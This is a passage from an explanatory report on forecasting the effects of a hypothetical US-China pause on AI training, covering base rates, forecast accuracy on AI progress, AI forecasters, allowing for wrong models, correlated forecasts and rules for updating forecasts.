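| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows have an unfair advantage because they use frequencies that Tetlock could calculate only in 2022. Specialists still beat them on nuclear weapons at 10 and 25 years, but did no better than anyone else on borders. One explanation, from the commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), is that nuclear proliferation is technical enough for outsiders to miss important facts. If so, specialists may be better than others at forecasting whether inspectors could find hidden chips, but probably not at forecasting whether a new American president would leave the pause.

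The results make long-range forecasting look somewhat better than it is, because Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly and the period was fairly calm. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5%, while the others put it at 13%. The specialists scored better because there was no war, and would have scored worse if there had been one. A good record from quiet years is therefore weak evidence that somebody can forecast a catastrophe.

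Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period got longer. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a breach in every six months of the example pause should give a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of a breach over the full two years.

### Forecasts about AI

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of 172 questions that had been resolved by 2025. Both did badly on AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that level in July 2025. Across that question and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average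 probability of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%.

The forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply slow to expect change. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

The tournament doesn't help much in deciding whose view of catastrophe to trust. Accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's mind.

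Newer forecasts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3 to 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges that before the survey closed, the research group METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

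In February 2026, the panel also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030, but AI had roughly drawn level by July. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, had used a simple trend line to project that AI would draw level in November 2026. That was a much better guide than the panel's forecasts, although drawing level with superforecasters is easier than beating them.

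Forecasters seem to have underestimated AI in research mathematics as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that its median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites this as an example of forecasters underestimating the speed of AI progress.

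Some AI forecasts have been about right or too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the average forecaster in a survey about 2025 was about right on test scores, underestimated companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten of its author's predictions and finds mathematics far ahead of schedule, video and practical planning roughly on schedule, and milestones overall arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected.

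On that record, a forecaster who expects a milestone in 12 months should consider eight or nine months instead. But Astral Codex Ten points out that AI's abilities tend to rise together, so a dozen missed forecasts may all come from one big mistake. Correcting for faster progress matters more for some pause forecasts than for others. For example, faster progress would raise the chance that a public model passes the sealed tasks by 2030 both with and without a pause, so it might hardly change the difference between the two chances.

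### AI systems as forecasters

A government could also ask AI for the forecasts. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In Metaculus's summer comparison, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, but the gap could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

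Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that ForecastBench compares today's AI with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, mostly working alone. It also objects that many of the questions can be answered from sports or climate records. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute also lists the old 2024 baseline as a weakness.

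Even if AI has caught up on ordinary questions, it may not be able to forecast the effects of a pause. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Researchers there are now testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game they can replay after changing a single decision. For now, an AI forecast of whether the US Senate will approve a treaty deserves more weight than an AI forecast of the treaty's effects.

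### Allowing for a wrong model

A model's answer is only the probability of an event if the model is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for the alternative:

P(event) = P(sound) × P(event if sound) + P(unsound) × P(event if unsound)

Suppose a model of the inspectorate gives a 10% chance that inspectors will confirm a breach before 2030. The forecaster thinks the model is 60% likely to be sound. If it isn't, she would fall back on 35%, which is within the 20% to 40% that history suggested. Her forecast is then

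0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35% = 20%

The fallback has to be a best estimate of what happens if the model is wrong, not the worst case. A fallback of 100% would raise the forecast to 46%, and any doubt about a model would make the forecast more alarming.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to fail. The theory behind it can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age without knowing about radioactivity. The model can leave something out, as when American bomb designers ignored one nuclear reaction in 1954 and got a 15-megaton explosion instead of the four to eight megatons they had predicted. Or somebody can miscalculate, as when NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

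"Probing the Improbable" developed the formula for tiny risks, where it matters most. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the true figure is about one in a million. Such a small chance of error would hardly change a forecast of 10%. The models behind pause forecasts are much more likely to be flawed, so allowing for that can double even a probability that size.

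The 60% is a judgement, but the record of similar models can inform it. In the earlier comparison of 28 regulations, the predicted total cost was about right in at most 11 cases, or 39%. That suggests 60% is high for an untested model of a policy's effects. With 40% instead, the forecast above would be 25%.

### Setting the range

People can't check a range around a probability against the outcome, as they can a range around a quantity such as the size of a fall in share prices. The pause will either last or not, and nobody will observe whether the right probability was 60% or 75%. The range only shows how far the forecast might move if the forecaster changed a debatable assumption or learned more. Four steps produce such a range for the 68% chance that the example pause lasts its full two years.

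1. **Compare the model with the base rate.** History alone gave 82% to 91%. The forecaster should be able to explain why she is at least 14 points lower, and here she can, because she doubts the inspections and expects a new American president during the pause. Without such reasons she should move towards the base rate.
2. **Vary the assumption that matters most.** If the chance that inspections deter cheating for long enough runs from 30% to 90%, the forecast runs from 62% to 74%. If the chance that a new president leaves runs from 25% down to 5%, it runs from 60% to 76%. The American election therefore matters slightly more than the inspections, and the range so far is 60% to 76%.
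3. **Ask independent forecasters.** They should answer before they see her number. If she can't find any, she can still allow for disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty accounted for only about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and differences between experts for the rest. A range that reflects one person's doubts should therefore be about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of two), which gives 57% to 79%.
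4. **Widen for distance in time and lack of precedent.** The end of 2029 is only three years away, so distance adds little. But no countries have ever agreed to cap AI training, so she stretches the range to 55% to 85%, with the top close to the historical rate.

The fourth step matters far more for catastrophe, where the forecast covers decades and no past case is closely comparable.

### Agreement among people who share sources

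Independent forecasters are harder to find than they seem. If the errors of n forecasters have a correlation of r with one another, their average is worth only as much as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. Twenty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about two. If they have all read the same three reports, the correlation could easily be that high.

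In an extreme example from Good Judgment, forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices that the model had seen. Averaging those forecasts with the market prices would add almost no information, however sophisticated the model's reasoning looked.

The catastrophe estimates in Li Gan's three papers and the AI Futures Project's example have the same problem and should count as one estimate, not four. The simplest check is to trace each number to its source.

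Independent arguments for a forecast increase the confidence it deserves. If two arguments each have a 40% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 16%. If both depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance can be as high as 40%.

Adding more forecasters doesn't help if they are much less skilled. In Metaculus's summer comparison, the ten best AI systems nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question.

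### The forecasts in one table

The table below uses judgement to rate confidence in direction, size and timing separately, because there can be good evidence that a pause would lower share prices even when nobody knows by how much. "High" means at least a 90% chance of being right, "medium" 70% to 90%, and "low" less than 70%. The size of an effect counts as right if it is within a factor of two, and a probability counts as right if careful further work would move it by less than ten percentage points.

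| Forecast for the example pause | Best estimate | Range | Main support | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public model passes half of the sealed tasks by the end of 2030 | 71%, against about 90% without a pause | 65% to 80% | Trends in compute and algorithms | High | Medium | Medium |
| Somebody breaks the training limit | 33% | 20% to 57% | A few past agreements, adjusted by judgement | – | Low | Low |
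| Inspectors confirm a breach before 2030 | 20% | 10% to 35% | A model weighted with a fallback | – | Low | Low |
| The US and China stay bound for two years | 68% | 55% to 85% | Nine past agreements and Gan's model | – | Low | Medium |
| Immediate fall in the S&P 500 | 17% | 0% to 34% | McCluskey's model, corrected | High | Low | Medium |
| Change in the risk of catastrophe, if it starts at 10% | Down 3 points | Down 8 to up 2 | Gan's equation and judgement | Medium | Low | Low |

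Some ratings follow from the earlier numbers. If the fall in share prices follows a bell curve that matches its forecast range, there is about a 90% chance that prices fall at all, but only a 64% chance that they fall by between 8.5% and 34%. The catastrophe forecast gave a 25% weight to the case in which a pause does harm, so the chance that a pause reduces the risk is 75%.

Forecasts of timing deserve medium confidence when the timing depends on an identifiable event. Share prices should fall mostly before the pause starts, as investors learn of it, and the pause is most likely to collapse after the new US president takes office in January 2029. But a breach could stay hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did, so forecasts of when it would be discovered deserve little confidence.

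### What should change the forecasts

A forecaster should decide in advance which events would change her mind and by how much, because afterwards it is easy to explain away whatever happened. The figures below are judgements, but they are consistent with the estimates above.

| Observable event | Forecast it affects | Now | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US Senate approves the pause as a treaty | The pause lasts two years | 68% | 74% | 64% |
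| By the end of 2028, a model trained within the limit matches the best model of 2027 | A public model passes half of the sealed tasks by the end of 2029 | 33% | 47% | 24% |
| The first full audit, at the end of 2028, leaves no chips unaccounted for | Somebody breaks the limit | 33% | 28% | 60% |
| The S&P 500 falls at least 20% before July 2027 | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 because of the pause | 17% | 10% | 19% |
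| Companies double their spending on safety research in 2028 | Cut in a 10% risk of catastrophe | 3 points | 5 points | 2 points |

The two later figures in each row, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to today's forecast. In the second row, the forecaster gives the event a 40% chance, and 0.4 × 47% + 0.6 × 24% is about 33%. If both possible results would raise her forecast, she should raise it now.

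This rule also keeps people from reading too much into good news. A clean audit lowers the chance of a breach by only five points, because clean audits are likely even when somebody is cheating or soon will be. A failed audit is much rarer, so it changes the forecast much more.

Forecasts should also change as time passes without a collapse. If a pause survives its first year, the forecast that it will last both years should rise to about 76%. It would rise to 82% if the risk of collapse were spread evenly over the two years, but the change of president makes the second year riskier.

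People often revise their forecasts too much after dramatic news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, according to Good Judgment, markets swung sharply towards the view that the US Federal Reserve had finished raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Federal Reserve had given no such signal, and they were right. An angry speech in Beijing during the pause would probably justify a similarly small revision, unless inspectors also lost access to a site.

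### False confidence and empty caution

Forecasters can be overconfident, or so cautious that their forecasts are useless. The interval score, a standard way of grading ranges, penalises both faults. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast range for the fall | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
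|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 30% | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| 0% to 34% | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The forecaster in the last row was never at risk of being wrong, but still gets the worst score.

Readers can often spot false confidence before any result is known. One sign is a forecast that stays the same whatever the terms of the pause. A limit as low as MIRI's would affect companies very differently from one that rises every year. Another sign is a range produced by varying one model's inputs without allowing for the model itself being wrong. Probabilities very close to 0% or 100% also need unusually good evidence. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Mathematical Olympiad implied that events they considered this unlikely would happen only about once in 43 times.

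An overcautious forecaster may say that a pause "could" harm the economy. That is true of almost any policy, and no result could refute it. Giving every outcome a 50% chance avoids commitment in a similar way. On the nuclear questions, where few countries changed status, always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, far worse than the 0.12 from predicting no change over 25 years.

Some people argue firmly for or against a pause while saying that nobody can predict what it would do. They are relying on an unstated forecast. When asked what they expect to have happened by the end of 2029, and what would surprise them, they can usually give at least a rough number to compare with the table.
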